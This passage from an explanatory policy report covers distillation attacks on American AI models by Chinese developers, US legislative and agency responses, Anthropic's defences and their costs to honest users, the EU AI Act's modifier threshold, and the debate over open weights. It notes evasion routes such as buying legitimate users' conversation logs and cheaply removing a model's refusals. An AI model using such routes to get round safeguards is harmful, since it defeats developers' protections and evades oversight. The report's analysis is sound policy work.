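The US government has accused and threatened Chinese companies more than it has acted against them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions on 21 July 2026, the day before Kratsios accused Moonshot (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said that distillation was a core part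 of several of these companies' strategies and that the Chinese government probably knew about it (ExecutiveGov, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. Apex was added in November, but over chips. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would punish foreign companies for distilling American models. The House had passed it by July, according to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass it, arguing that it would give more time to develop AI safely.

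Existing law is difficult to use. The Chinese article explains that American prosecutors can rarely reach suspects abroad, and that a company claiming theft of trade secrets would struggle to prove that particular answers gave a rival's model a particular ability. Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would only have NIST develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation. In MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, one of the bill's sponsors argues, as Hansen does, that each month without theft is a month to build safeguards.

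Companies have done more on their own. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new measures cut the amount of data that distillers collected from Claude by 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. According to Zhou, users can no longer edit a conversation's history to extract this reasoning, and older Claude models can't read what newer ones wrote. A classifier checks for signs of bulk collection, and Anthropic bans suspicious accounts or cuts their quotas.

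The estimate comes from Anthropic and measures how much data distillers took, which may not be proportional to the loss in their models' ability. A distiller who had been collecting far more data than it needed could lose 90% of it with little effect on its model. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

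Zhipu's delay is better evidence that the measures matter. An anonymous source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for holding up GLM-5.5. If that is right, at least one leading Chinese developer depended on American models enough to miss a deadline when access got harder. But this is only one person's account, and Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 in the same month.

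Defences against distillation also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still mean up to a million mistaken blocks for every billion legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, even when the user gets no answer. Several developers had to rewrite software that used Claude. The company also gave up trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. A user wrongly identified as a distiller would then get worse answers without knowing it.

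Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some distillers also buy records of conversations from people with legitimate accounts, which is hard for developers to detect. Distillers can also learn from an open-weight model that has learned from Claude. American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models as well. The same article says that Thinking Machines used several other models, including Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

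### Rules for people who modify models

A law can also assign duties to whoever alters a released model. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, somebody who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

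This threshold leaves out almost every enhancement that Davidson and colleagues studied, since most of them used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. If a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as much as the largest Chinese models, a modifier would become its provider after using about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An enhancement that used 1% of the training compute would take 2 × 10²³, one thirty-third of that amount. Removing a model's refusals takes much less compute than that, and a new scaffold requires no training. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

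The high threshold is practical because thousands of companies fine-tune models on their own documents, and most of them make no difference to public safety. If the threshold were 1%, some would have to do paperwork meant for large AI developers, and criminals would still ignore the rule. The law could instead apply based on what a modification does, such as removing refusals or greatly raising the model's score on a hacking test. That would match the actual risk more closely, but somebody would have to run the tests.

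American proposals define modified models by their origin. According to Zhou, the Senate's draft defence budget law for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using a wide range of Chinese models and anything substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The ban would cover much smaller changes than the EU rule does. It also has a different purpose, which is to protect the department from models it doesn't trust, and it wouldn't stop anyone else from downloading them.

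### The marginal-risk test

All these measures rest on the assumption that open weights add enough danger to justify the measures' drawbacks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a way to check this. Researchers should identify a specific threat, then ask how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences already exist. They should then produce evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add, ask how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the same instructions are in a library. Kapoor and colleagues found that studies claiming to show risks from open weights had often skipped some of these steps.

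Measuring what a new model adds to existing ones is a good way to avoid vague alarm, but the result depends heavily on which models researchers choose for the comparison. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro added nothing compared with DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, but a great deal compared with K3, which had been public for only a few months. Wallace and colleagues warned about this problem, where each release looks harmless compared with the last. Researchers can avoid it by measuring what all open-weight models add together, though no single developer is responsible for that total.

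### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against non-proliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think it is better to prepare for misuse than to try to keep models from malicious users. They argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since someone who asks for a persuasive email may be planning a marketing campaign or a fraud. Like Toner, they think restrictions would need increasingly intrusive enforcement as training gets cheaper. They also argue that restrictions would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a weakness in one model could affect every product built on it.

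Jensen Huang made a similar point about "one single point of attack" in July, when he defended open Chinese models. He also said that free AI should be great for chips, which his company sells. His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. However, five or six closed models from different developers would also avoid reliance on a single model.

The more certain benefits of open weights are privacy for users, access for outside researchers, and competition that keeps prices down. Lower prices help both attackers and defenders. David Sacks, who called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, has also accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

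*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Toner was answering, makes the opposing case. They want to keep dangerous systems from terrorists and have rival states deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. They argue that attackers have a lasting advantage in some areas. A pathogen spreads faster than anyone can vaccinate a population, and power and water companies often run old software that they rarely update. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same tool makes everyone less safe. They compare advanced chips to the uranium needed for a bomb.

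The policy analyst Dean Ball reluctantly reached a similar conclusion, writing in July 2026 that without a major breakthrough in safety, publishing frontier weights was becoming too dangerous for national security. Critics said he was speaking for OpenAI, which he denied.

Part of this dispute is factual, and the answer depends on the threat. Defenders can release a software patch in hours, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but open-source maintainers have fallen far behind on fixing the flaws Anthropic reported to them. For new diseases, where remedies are slower, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have the better argument. The answer also depends on how long restrictions delay the spread. A four-month delay may not justify losing the benefits of open weights, but a five-year delay probably would for some capabilities. Researchers could also find out how much followers gain from distillation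 and how quickly China's chipmakers are catching up, and the answers would change the value of the measures described here.

People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about releasing a model. Suppose its release brings a benefit *B* and adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe with cost *C*. The release is worthwhile if

*pC* < *B*

Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the benefit is good should accept a risk of up to 1%. Someone who thinks it would be 10,000 times as bad, perhaps because it could kill people who would otherwise have had descendants for centuries, should accept at most 0.01%. Testing the model can't settle which of them is right, or how much misuse is worth tolerating to keep a few companies or governments from controlling the most powerful technology.

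People may also disagree about who should benefit. Transformer supports chip controls because it thinks it would be bad for the United States if China had the better AI. An Indian company that builds its products on Qwen has no reason to share that preference, and it would lose access to new Qwen models if China restricted their export or American controls prevented Alibaba from training them.
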